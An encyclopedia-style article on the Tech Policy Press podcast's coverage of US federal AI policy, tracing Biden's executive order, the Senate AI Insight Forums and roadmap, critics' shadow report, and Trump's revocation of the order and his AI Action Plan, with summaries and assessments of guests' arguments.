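# The Sunday Show's coverage of US federal AI policy under Biden and Trump

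## The podcast and the federal policies it followed

The Tech Policy Press Podcast, called The Sunday Show until 2025, is an interview podcast on technology and democracy. Its publisher is Tech Policy Press, a US nonprofit publication whose editor, Justin Hendrix, hosts most episodes. From 2023 to 2026, the podcast followed federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) under Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Biden issued a broad executive order on AI, and a group of senators held private forums on possible laws. Trump then revoked Biden's order, published his own plan and tried to stop states from regulating AI.

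### Publisher, host and format

Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press and, with small individual donors, provided most of its first funding. In *About Us*, Tech Policy Press gives its aim as "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", and its concerns include concentrated power, labour, surveillance, racism and elections. Its 2025 funders included the MacArthur, Ford and Knight foundations, the Omidyar Network and Reset.tech, and the search company DuckDuckGo made a donation. Tech Policy Press says that it makes editorial judgments independently of donors. It also discloses that it occasionally publishes people whose organisations share its funders, which is relevant to the podcast because many of its guests come from nonprofits.

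Hendrix came from the business side of media. According to Tech Policy Press' *Justin Hendrix*, Hendrix spent more than a decade at The Economist, in roles that included vice president for business development and innovation, and was later executive director of NYC Media Lab. Hendrix also teaches at New York University's engineering school.

A typical episode is one conversation with one to four guests, often about a new book, a report or that week's news. Some episodes have two separate segments, and a few use conference recordings. Tech Policy Press' *Podcast* gives the schedule as "weekly (and sometimes more often)". The median episode lasts 41 minutes and most last between 33 and 47, according to Tech Policy Press' entry in the directory PlayPodcasts. Episodes on breaking federal news can be much shorter. The one on Congress's proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws ran just under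 20 minutes. Episodes have their own pages on the publisher's website, with an introduction, a link to the audio and in many cases a transcript. Hendrix (2025), *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*, is one such page, for a 26-minute interview.

Other people also host episodes. Ramsha Jahangir, the deputy editor, hosts many of the episodes on European subjects, and Cristiano Lima-Strong, an editor who joined Hendrix for the episode on state AI laws, has led a panel on child safety. Contributing editor Dean Jackson has hosted discussions of Supreme Court cases and content moderation. Anika Collier Navaroli, a fellow at the publication, made a separate series of interviews in 2025, and the audio reporter Rebecca Rand has reported segments and produced whole episodes.

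Tech Policy Press published 86 episodes in 2025, according to *Top 15 Most Listened Tech Policy Press Podcasts in 2025* (Hendrix, 2025). *The Top 20 Tech Policy Press Podcasts of 2022* (Hendrix, 2022) reports almost 100 episodes and nearly 200 guests for that year. Directory totals differ, with one showing 309 episodes in May 2026 and another 300 that November. Even 309 looks too low, because subtracting the publisher's counts for 2022 and 2025 and the 29 episodes of early 2026 leaves about a hundred for 2023 and 2024 together, or fewer than one a week for a show that often released two. Directories are therefore a weak basis for claiming that the podcast never covered something.

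Episodes on federal AI policy ranked ninth and tenth among the podcast's 15 most-heard of 2025. The ninth was about Trump's AI Action Plan, and the tenth was about the December order against state AI laws. An episode about the European Union's fine on Elon Musk's company X ranked first.

The change of name has no exact date. The publisher used both names for years. Tech Policy Press' *April 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) calls the podcast The Sunday Show, while episode descriptions from the same year refer to "the Tech Policy Press podcast". The Metacast app's listing still had the old title when its newest episode was from 29 June 2025. Tech Policy Press' listing on Apple Podcasts has the new title above a 2025 copyright line, which puts the switch in the second half of that year. Some directories kept the old name longer. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Sunday Show*, which dates the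 podcast's founding to 2021, still used it in an entry last modified in November 2025.

### Orders, guidance, drafts and preemption

Many of the podcast guests' arguments depend on a policy's legal form, which determines who must obey the policy and who can cancel it.

An executive order is a written directive that a president uses to shape policy, mainly by instructing federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report from the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for members of Congress, explains that the authority rests on long acceptance that it belongs to the office. A valid order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president voids it, and a new president can do so with a signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive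 Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of an order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's in January 2009.

The OMB guidance discussed here is a set of instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget on how federal agencies may use and buy AI. It governs the agencies' own conduct and affects private companies mainly as suppliers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, which draws on the Congressional Research Service, how easily a president can reverse a policy depends on whether the government made it by executive order, agency policy statement or formal rule. OMB guidance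 most closely resembles a policy statement. A later administration can replace it with a new memorandum, as Trump's budget office did in April 2025 with the guidance it had inherited from Biden's.

A discussion draft is the text of a possible bill, which its sponsor releases for comment before introducing it. It has no legal force, and the sponsor can rewrite or drop it without a vote. Drafts still matter in a dispute because they turn general principles into wording that opponents can attack. Senator Marsha Blackburn released text for a federal AI framework in 2026. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) described it as the first such text that Congress could consider and said it faced significant political hurdles.

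Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer this from the federal law's structure and purpose. The usual grounds for that inference, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Preemption*, are that nobody could comply with both laws at once or that the state law frustrates the federal law's purpose.

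A federal statute that preempts state law is much harder to undo than an executive order or a memorandum. A president cannot repeal it alone, so states could not act on the matter it covered until Congress passed a new law. The moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, would have preempted state law in this way. An executive order that only objects to state laws does not, so the White House has also had to seek legislation.

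### Chronology

- **September to December 2023:** Senators Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young host nine closed-door AI Insight Forums.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **28 March 2024:** OMB issues its guidance on federal agencies' use of AI.
- **15 May 2024:** The four senators publish their roadmap for AI policy.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order on the first day of his second term.
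- **23 July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which targets state AI laws.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House releases a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt certain state AI laws.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government reviews of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

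Nothing on this list is an act of Congress. The Senate held a series of meetings and produced a report, and everything else came from the executive branch, where the next president can reverse it. The March 2026 framework resulted directly from the December order, which directed White House officials to draft recommendations for a uniform national policy, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The framework creates no duties for companies, and Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) advised them to expect state requirements to continue alongside any federal legislation.

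The June 2026 order complicates the contrast between Biden as a regulator of AI and Trump as a deregulator. It invites developers to submit certain advanced models to federal agencies for review 30 days before release. Trump had planned to sign a similar text on 21 May but pulled back because he worried it would hinder US competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The abandoned draft reportedly allowed the government up to 90 days. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) judged that the core of the plan, including classified government review, remained in the final order. It is unclear how voluntary the system is. Reddy reported in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks the government had used it to shape the release terms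 of two of the most powerful models.

### Which episodes bear on federal AI policy

At least ten episodes of The Sunday Show between April 2023 and January 2026 had federal AI policy as a main subject, judging by their titles and published descriptions.

| Date | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | A Commerce Department inquiry into AI accountability | Ellen P. Goodman, National Telecommunications and Information Administration |
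| May 2024 | The Senate roadmap | Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; Claudia Ruiz, UnidosUS |
| Spring 2024 | A "shadow report" answering the roadmap | Sarah West, AI Now Institute; Nasser Eledroos, Color of Change; Paramita Shah, Just Futures Law; Cynthia Conti-Cook, Surveillance Resistance Lab |
| 26 January 2025 | Trump's first week, including his AI order | Damon Beres, The Atlantic |
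| 16 February 2025 | US and European positions at the Paris AI summit | Samir Jain, Center for Democracy & Technology; Neil Chilson, Abundance Institute; Olivia Zhu, former Biden official |
| 16 March 2025 | AI policy under Trump | Alondra Nelson, Institute for Advanced Study |
| 25 May 2025 | The moratorium | Cristiano Lima-Strong, Tech Policy Press |
| 24 July 2025 | The AI Action Plan | Sarah West; Maia Woluchem, Data & Society; Ryan Gerety, Athena Coalition |
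| 14 December 2025 | The order against state AI laws | Olivier Sylvain, Fordham Law School |
| 18 January 2026 | Trump's AI policy and ethnonationalism | Spencer Overton, George Washington University Law School |

Hendrix interviewed Montoya-Boyer and Ruiz hours after the senators released their report, according to the episode descriptions in Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show*, and the Action Plan episode appeared a day after the plan. Such early reactions are better evidence of how advocates received a policy than of how it worked in practice. Overton's episode presented an argument from a forthcoming academic paper and ran 54 minutes, about twice as long as the interview on the December order.

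Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, is a conspicuous gap in The Sunday Show's coverage. Tech Policy Press' PlayPodcasts page lists twelve episodes between 5 November 2023 and 7 January 2024, and none of their titles or descriptions mentions the order, though the European Union's AI Act had an episode at the start of October and another in December. Stanford Law School's *MC Weekly Update 10/30* discussed the order the day Biden signed it. Guests on The Sunday Show may well have discussed it in passing, and it came up as background in March 2025, when Hendrix interviewed Nelson, who had led work in Biden's White House that informed the order.

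A larger group of episodes touches on federal AI policy indirectly. Two, from August 2023 and January 2025, surveyed state AI legislation well before preemption became the main dispute in Washington. One from December 2023 was about whether the Food and Drug Administration could be a model for an AI regulator. Others concern the government's own use of AI: the Department of Government Efficiency under Musk, the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the military's Project Maven, and the software that Palantir supplies for immigration enforcement. OMB guidance applies to civilian uses such as immigration enforcement but not to the military ones, because it exempts AI that is part of a national security system.

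The table names seventeen guests. By the post each held at the time, ten worked for advocacy groups, research nonprofits or think tanks, three were academics, two were journalists, one was a serving federal official and one a former official. Nelson is counted as an academic, although she had served in Biden's White House. None was a sitting member of Congress or a representative of an AI company. Legislators have appeared on the podcast to discuss other subjects. Representative Zoe Lofgren discussed surveillance law in September 2026, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed liability for AI in October. People from industry also appear, sometimes as critics of their employers, like the two Google employees who had signed a petition against the company's immigration contracts. The count covers ten of several hundred episodes and cannot establish an editorial line,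 because it leaves out anyone who declined an invitation and a guest's employer does not determine what the guest argued.

The podcast and the publication also draw on each other, so they need to be distinguished carefully. Hendrix invited Sylvain on after Sylvain had published an article on Tech Policy Press predicting that the December order would fail in court. The site's monthly summaries of Washington news are a separate kind of source. *January 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2025) covered Trump's return to office, and two of its four authors worked for a consultancy that advises public interest foundations and nonprofits.

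## Biden's executive order and the Senate's AI forums

### What the order and the guidance required

Biden's executive order mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies, many with deadlines. Its main requirement for private companies was that any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations notify the Commerce Department and share the results of its safety tests. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order also directed the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for such tests and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set rules for the government's own AI.

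The Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-24-10 of 28 March 2024. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly list of its AI uses. The strictest rules covered AI that could affect people's safety or rights, such as a system that helps decide who gets benefits. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to assess the risks of each such system, test it in realistic conditions and monitor it, or stop using it. If it affected rights, they also had to check it for discrimination and, where practicable, let people appeal to a human. Chief AI officers could grant written waivers.

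Like the order, the OMB guidance had no episode of its own in the weeks after its release. None of the 30 episodes that Tech Policy Press released between 11 February and 16 June 2024 had it as a stated subject, and the three that followed its release dealt with women's rights, online communities and a lawsuit by Musk's company X. The order came up in interviews with two officials, in February and June 2024, and briefly in an episode on the Senate's plans, but nobody named the guidance in those conversations. In June, Hendrix played an extract about better customer service from a speech by OMB's director, Shalanda Young.

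### Three officials on the limits of their powers

Six months before Biden signed the order, Ellen Goodman came on the show to explain a federal inquiry into AI accountability. Goodman was on loan from Rutgers University to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a small Commerce Department agency that advises the president. The NTIA had published 34 questions about how outsiders could check companies' claims about their AI. In *AI Accountability and the Risks of Social Interfaces* (Hendrix, 2023), Goodman said the agency had no power to regulate, so the inquiry would end in a report with recommendations.

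Goodman saw several practical obstacles to auditing AI. Auditors might need to see a model's training data and the later training that teaches it which requests to refuse, and Goodman expected companies to object that this would expose trade secrets. Academics had warned of a shortage of people qualified to do the work. General-purpose models are harder to audit because an auditor cannot know in advance what customers will use them for. Goodman also doubted that every goal could be reduced to a technical standard, and noted that standards bodies are not very democratic. The inquiry drew roughly 1,447 written comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023).

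Alvaro Bedoya's agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could act against companies directly. It enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and in December 2023 it announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Staff had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. They also called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of someone employees later described as a white woman with blonde hair.

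Bedoya, one of the FTC's five commissioners, argued in *FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya on Algorithmic Fairness, Voice Cloning, and the Future* (Hendrix, 2024) that existing law already covered such harm. Under a test that Congress wrote in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Bedoya said the Rite Aid case was the first in which the commission made clear that the test applies to algorithms. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. If Rite Aid resumes using it after that, it must test the system for bias before deployment and every year afterwards. The tests must cover combinations of age, sex and ethnicity, because a system can seem fair on each of these separately and still be biased against older Black women, for example.

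Hendrix asked how much of the problem the FTC could handle. Bedoya conceded that it could not cover everything, partly because the United States spends far less per head on the agency than comparable countries spend on theirs. Bedoya explained that the executive order could only encourage the FTC to act, because the commission was independent of the president. (Trump dismissed Bedoya in March 2025.) Despite the Rite Aid settlement, Bedoya wanted Congress to pass a general privacy law and clear rules for automated decisions about jobs, housing and health care.

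The show's fullest discussion of the order was Hendrix's June 2024 interview with Biden's science adviser, *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar* (Hendrix, 2024). Prabhakar compared AI with medicine, where clinical trials establish whether a drug is safe and effective enough for a particular disease. She said an AI model likewise needs testing for its particular use, with a higher standard for giving medical advice than for suggesting ideas for poems. She added that researchers were only beginning to learn how to do such testing. She said NIST, which had opened an AI Safety Institute to work on the problem, needed much more money, and she blamed Republican budget caps for a recent cut in federal research spending.

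Prabhakar named fake nude images, mostly of women and girls, as the first harm that generative AI had caused on a massive scale. The White House had responded by asking companies for voluntary help. Some payment processors, for instance, were not enforcing terms of use that already barred such business. She also wanted Congress to legislate. Hendrix quoted a nurses' union representative who said some employers were using AI to monitor staff in ways that degraded their jobs, and Prabhakar agreed.

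Hendrix ended by asking whether Silicon Valley's interests had too much influence on the government's thinking about the future. Prabhakar, who lives in Palo Alto, replied that the public had gone from believing technology could do no harm to believing almost the opposite, and that the outcome would depend on the choices of people inside companies. This did not answer the question. Neither mentioned the order's strongest constraint on those companies, its reporting requirement for large models.

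### The Insight Forums

Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced the forums in June 2023, saying that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. Tech Policy Press, the podcast's publisher, sarcastically contrasted the European Union, which was close to passing its AI Act, with US senators busy "posing for pictures with the CEOs of AI companies" in an episode description of 1 October 2023. The remark fitted the only forum held by then, on 13 September, which featured Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*. But the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* pointed out that early reports had focused on the famous names and that labour, civil society and academic experts also attended.

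*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a written work from the same publisher, is the best record of the series and combines attendance lists with interviews. The four senators moderated each session and invited their colleagues. They kept the press out, and at the first forum the senators in the audience could not ask questions. Later sessions were shorter and freer. The fourth gave sixteen guests two hours, which some of them thought was too short. At the eighth, Schumer gave each guest up to thirty seconds to estimate the probability of AI causing a catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

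The table gives the attendance that Miller recorded.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Guests | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening session | 22 | About 60% from prominent technology companies |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Included investors, AI companies, academics and the NAACP |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | Five union leaders, four from the technology industry |
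| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | Seven from industry, three academics, two from civil society |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections | 18 | Included Google, Meta, civil rights groups and two state officials |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Included Match Group, Mozilla, Color of Change and a union |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | Included three unions, news and film trade groups |
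| 8 | 6 December | Catastrophic risks | 17 | Included OpenAI, Anthropic, investors and academics |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | Mostly technology and defence; two civil society groups and one union |

The total of 165 matches the figure in Fortune (2023), though two people attended twice. After six forums, industry was the largest group, with 44 of 108 guests (about 41 percent). Nearly 40 had come from civil society and 14 from academia. Miller's civil society category includes unions and think tanks as different as the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation.

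Seats are an incomplete measure of influence, however, because the number of senators attending varied. More than 65 came to the first forum, where technology companies were most prominent. Miller lists eleven senators besides the hosts at one or both of the 8 November sessions. The eighth forum drew two and the ninth five. Most senators who attended any forum therefore probably heard the first panel, which was the least balanced. The ninth was lopsided in a different way. Schumer's opening remarks mentioned China or Chinese investors eight times, industry guests asked for "big bets" on AI, and Matthew Biggs, the president of an engineers' union, objected that billions in public money needed strict oversight.

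In a 2024 floor speech in the Congressional Record, one senator answered these complaints by saying that the hosts "needed to hear from" the industry because it runs the technology, and that leaders from civil rights groups and unions had sat beside the executives. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, wrote in their final report that they had wanted experts to challenge each other candidly. Privacy may have helped with that, but Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. The senators published the guest list and links to written statements, so the public could see what participants had submitted but not which arguments had persuaded anyone.

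### The roadmap and the civil rights episode

The most concrete proposal in the senators' 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, was to raise federal spending on non-military AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had chaired. Schmidt was also one of the two people who attended two forums.

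The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group mostly left the details of regulation to committees. The senators wrote that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws must apply to AI, and they encouraged committees to look for gaps and, if necessary, require transparency and testing for high-risk uses. They described discrimination cautiously, acknowledging that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", meaning harm that falls more heavily on one group even if unintended. They asked committees to explore how AI might affect some groups differently, "both positively and negatively".

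On the day the roadmap was released, Hendrix interviewed Claudia Ruiz, a civil rights policy analyst at the Latino organisation UnidosUS, and Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. *Making Civil Rights a Priority in US AI Policy* (Hendrix, 2024), the page for the 35-minute interview, describes it as covering "the good and the bad" in the roadmap and how to set better priorities. Tech Policy Press published the interview only as audio and, as of June 2026, had not added the transcript promised on the page.

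A few days later, UnidosUS published *Congress Must Take Decisive Action to Address AI Risks*, in which Laura MacCleery, the organisation's senior policy director, praised the senators for acknowledging bias, a lack of accountability and risks to privacy. She added that, after a year of work, "mere acknowledgment is not enough" and Congress had to act. The previous autumn, in Axios' *Black, Latino leaders zero in on AI* (2023), Ruiz had used the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to explain how AI systems can reproduce bias.

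Both guests' organisations contributed to the senators' first forum. Maya Wiley, the Leadership Conference's president, attended, and UnidosUS's president submitted *Written Statement of Janet Murguía* (Murguía, 2023). UnidosUS objected to what the senators had done with the advice they received, a criticism that is harder to dismiss by pointing to who took part.

### The shadow report

A week later, the show spent 38 minutes with four people who helped write *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, a "shadow report" that nonprofits and academics assembled in a few days in a shared online document. The report collected existing research and proposals that its authors thought the Senate should have started from. It called the lack of a public purpose for so much taxpayer money "a glaring failure".

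In *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy* (Hendrix, 2024), Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, said that companies had dominated the forums and that the roadmap reflected this. Nasser Eledroos of the racial justice group Color of Change acknowledged that the group had taken part, but said that many of the report's other backers had not. Miller's lists for the second to ninth forums support this for the four organisations on the episode. Color of Change's president attended the sixth, but nobody from AI Now, Just Futures Law or the Surveillance Resistance Lab is listed. West's description of companies as "dominant" fits the first and last forums better than the series as a whole.

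The authors found four main things missing from the roadmap:

- **Civil rights.** Paromita Shah of Just Futures Law, which works on immigration, saw a "complete lack of awareness" of how AI could automate decisions to deport or detain people or to separate families. Shah made a milder version of the same complaint about Biden's order, and podcast guests took up the charge that Biden's policy served industry in 2025.
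- **Market power.** West argued that without action on competition, public money would flow to the few large companies that already dominated AI.
- **Government secrecy.** Cynthia Conti-Cook of the Surveillance Resistance Lab described a New York City chatbot that suggested employers could take workers' tips. The city's own report listed its training data as proprietary.
- **Present harm.** West objected that the senators treated AI as speculative although researchers had already documented many of its effects.

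The roadmap's text supports some of these criticisms more than others. Shah overstated the first, since the senators did discuss civil rights law and said that AI should not violate it. But they proposed no new right or prohibition in that passage, and on immigration they asked for easier entry for highly skilled scientists and engineers. West had a stronger case on competition. In the innovation chapter, the senators discussed help for startups and asked for a review of federal laws that might hold companies back. They treated regulation as more of an obstacle to competition than the size of the largest firms. The phrase "some have concerns" also supports West's complaint about speculation.

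Conti-Cook's criticism needs more qualification, because the senators said the government must test AI before buying it and wanted agencies to consider the views of affected people. They also wanted agencies to buy systems faster once they had passed the tests, which could worry someone who thinks vendors are already weakening the safeguards. Her argument was strongest where it came from her own legal work. She had represented a prisoner who wanted to know how staff were supposed to answer a decisive question in a tool that scored prisoners' risk. The prison refused to release the training manual, calling it a trade secret, and when the lawyers obtained it, the instructions were vague.

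Eledroos misstated one example on the episode, saying that a false facial recognition match in Detroit had led to a woman's eight-month detention. The woman, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when police arrested her in 2023, and they held her for about eleven hours. Her case still illustrates the danger of relying on such a match.

Hendrix pressed the authors on where they agreed with the Senate. Eledroos accepted that both reports supported investment in computer chips and a national computing resource for AI researchers, and said that racial justice and innovation could advance together. West questioned whether the government should invest billions in AI before deciding what problem it was meant to solve. In West's view, organisations mostly used AI to monitor people and to automate cuts in public services. Eledroos's position would keep much of the Senate's spending plan, with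 conditions, while West's could remove the reason for it.

As alternatives, West asked for legally enforceable rules. Shah wanted agencies to disclose their contracts with AI suppliers and to suspend or stop using systems with a record of violations. Eledroos wanted AI companies to get creators' permission before training on their work and welcomed states' efforts to legislate where Congress had not. No senator had replied to the report by the time of the recording.

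Three weeks later, before the Prabhakar interview, Hendrix played a speech in which Senator Amy Klobuchar defended the roadmap. Klobuchar said startups and civil rights leaders had taken part in the forums. "Some people love it, some people want to see some changes," she said, and called that a normal part of making laws.

Reactions elsewhere were also mixed, and complaints about vagueness came from well beyond the groups that the podcast had invited. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), a written survey of responses, reported praise from IBM, which had been represented at the first forum. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* described the roadmap as a step forward but argued that it exposed a lack of consensus. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024),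 published on the legal site Lawfare, noted criticism of the roadmap's focus on innovation and its lack of detail.

### What became of the roadmap

In November 2023, Schumer said AI legislation would take "months, not days, not years". The Senate session ended in January 2025 without a broad AI law or the emergency funding that the four senators had proposed. Klobuchar's bills on transparency for high-impact AI and on deceptive election content got through committee, but neither became law.

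West had predicted this on the shadow report episode, saying that the forums had "run out the clock". Conti-Cook went further and said that companies had bought the delay, but she offered no direct evidence. The bills' failure is consistent with her claim but does not show that the forums caused it. Congress had also failed to pass AI and privacy bills before the forums began. Goodman told Hendrix in April 2023 that dozens of proposed laws could have applied to the new AI models and that none had passed.

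One of the roadmap's smaller ideas did become law. The senators had supported considering legislation against nonconsensual intimate images and other harmful deepfakes, a problem Prabhakar had called the first mass harm of generative AI. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The roadmap may have helped, but the bill had its own sponsors and broad support in both parties.

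Wider protections remained proposals. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2025) that June, Senator Ed Markey, the sponsor of the AI Civil Rights Act, was still urging colleagues to legislate on AI's "real harms". A year later, two House members released a 269-page discussion draft. One of them, Lori Trahan, explained it on the podcast in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

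## Trump's revocation of the order and the AI Action Plan

### What ended and what replaced it

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 Biden directives. The revocation ended the requirement that companies report their largest training runs, along with many instructions to agencies about discrimination. The law professor Spencer Overton lists these instructions in "Ethnonationalism by Algorithm" (Howard Law Journal, 2026). For example, the Justice Department no longer had to coordinate civil rights enforcement on AI, and the housing department no longer had to explain how tenant-screening software could break fair housing law.

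Agencies had already finished much of this work, and revoking an order does not withdraw the documents it produced. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation judged in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* that this closely followed normal practice after a repeal. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Labor Department withdrew their guidance on discrimination by hiring software. Trump's order also called for an action plan within 180 days, to be "free from ideological bias", according to Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025).

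On 3 April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget replaced its guidance on the government's own use of AI. The new memorandum kept the chief AI officers, the yearly lists of AI uses and minimum safeguards for "high-impact" systems, including testing before use. Overton points out that it dropped the requirements to assess disparate impacts and differences between demographic groups. These rules therefore changed less than one might expect from the revocation alone, and the cuts were mainly to civil rights protections.

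### Nelson and the bias researchers

In the first weeks of Trump's term, the show covered Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) at least as much as the new AI orders. Tech Policy Press' *A National Heist?* (2025), an episode from 9 February, was about DOGE, which also came up repeatedly in March when Hendrix interviewed Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

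In *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025), Nelson said the Biden administration had wanted more AI in more agencies and more staff who understood it, rejecting the idea that it had wanted to keep AI out of government. She said it had also meant to use the government's buying power to get companies to build products that reflected democratic values. She worried that DOGE would leave agencies with more AI and less accountability, because automated processes are harder for outsiders to inspect. She also feared that staff cuts would leave nobody to help people after a hurricane or a death in a military family.

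Nelson thought Trump officials and researchers might agree that bias in AI was a problem. The officials complained of ideological bias, and researchers had long complained of racial and other bias, which has some of the same technical causes. Four months later, Trump used the government's buying power much as Nelson had described, but for the opposite purpose. His July order on "woke AI" treated diversity, equity and inclusion as the bias agencies should avoid in the AI they buy.

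J. Nathan Matias of Cornell, Emma Pierson of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown tried a similar appeal in April. They and more than 200 others had signed a letter affirming a scientific consensus that AI can worsen discrimination. The three wanted people on grant panels and in state legislatures to be able to cite it. In *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Hendrix, 2025), Pierson described the problem as poor product quality. She said speech recognition may fail on a Texan accent, and health software may underestimate the risks to Black patients. Venkatasubramanian added that an Indian company whose system understood Indian accents would take customers from an American company whose system did not.

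Hendrix raised evidence that language models are biased against conservative views. The guests agreed this deserved study, and Venkatasubramanian said nobody could do such research if bias were off limits. He also said companies did not dispute the science but feared a clash with the administration if they acted on it.

Thousands of papers support the letter's claim that AI systems can discriminate. Its further claim that governments need to enact guardrails is a political judgment, and someone can accept the research and still prefer to rely on existing law.

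### The Action Plan and the case for it

The 28-page AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 recommends measures to agencies and binds nobody by itself. Trump signed three orders that day to carry out parts of it:

- **Executive Order 14318** speeds up federal permits for large data centers and their power supply.
- **Executive Order 14319**, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", restricts which language models agencies may buy.
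- **Executive Order 14320** promotes the export of complete packages of American AI technology.

The White House based its case on competition with China. The AI Action Plan argued that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly built out its grid, and that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It predicted that countries unable to get American AI would turn to rivals. At the signing, Trump promised permits so fast that applicants would be surprised, and said the government would deal only with AI that pursued "truth, fairness, and strict impartiality".

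Anthropic, which later fell out with the administration, welcomed the plan's measures on infrastructure, federal use of AI and safety testing, but asked for stricter controls on chip exports. The podcast's guests did not discuss the plan's recommendations for research into how models work or for government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

*Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends* (Hendrix, 2025) is a 53-minute conversation between Hendrix and three critics of the plan. They recorded it in his Brooklyn office within hours of the plan's release, before Trump had signed the orders. Nobody on the episode argued for the plan. The guests were Sarah Myers West of AI Now, who had discussed the shadow report on the show a year earlier; Maia Woluchem, who ran a team on infrastructure at the research institute Data & Society; and Ryan Gerety, director of the Athena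 Coalition, an alliance of groups that campaign against Amazon's power. The haste shows in Gerety's repeated description of the plan as an executive order, which overstated its legal force.

### Data centers and local bargaining power

Gerety said that technology companies negotiating with states and towns buy large tracts of land, ask for as much electricity as a city uses, and then request tax breaks. The finished data center might employ 20 people. Gerety said local officials often agree because they badly need tax revenue and construction work, not because they are selling out the public. A government with more leverage could make the company pay for grid upgrades and renewable power. Gerety thought the AI Action Plan would weaken states' leverage because it suggested withholding some federal money from those with strict AI laws.

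Woluchem had found the same pressure in Pennsylvania, where residents told her team that the alternative to a data center might be a jail or an immigration detention facility. Myers West pointed out that the administration's own budget cuts had helped make local governments desperate. She also doubted the forecasts of economic benefits. When she checked the footnotes in the OpenAI paper *Infrastructure is Destiny*, many links were broken or led to consultants' figures that nobody could find online.

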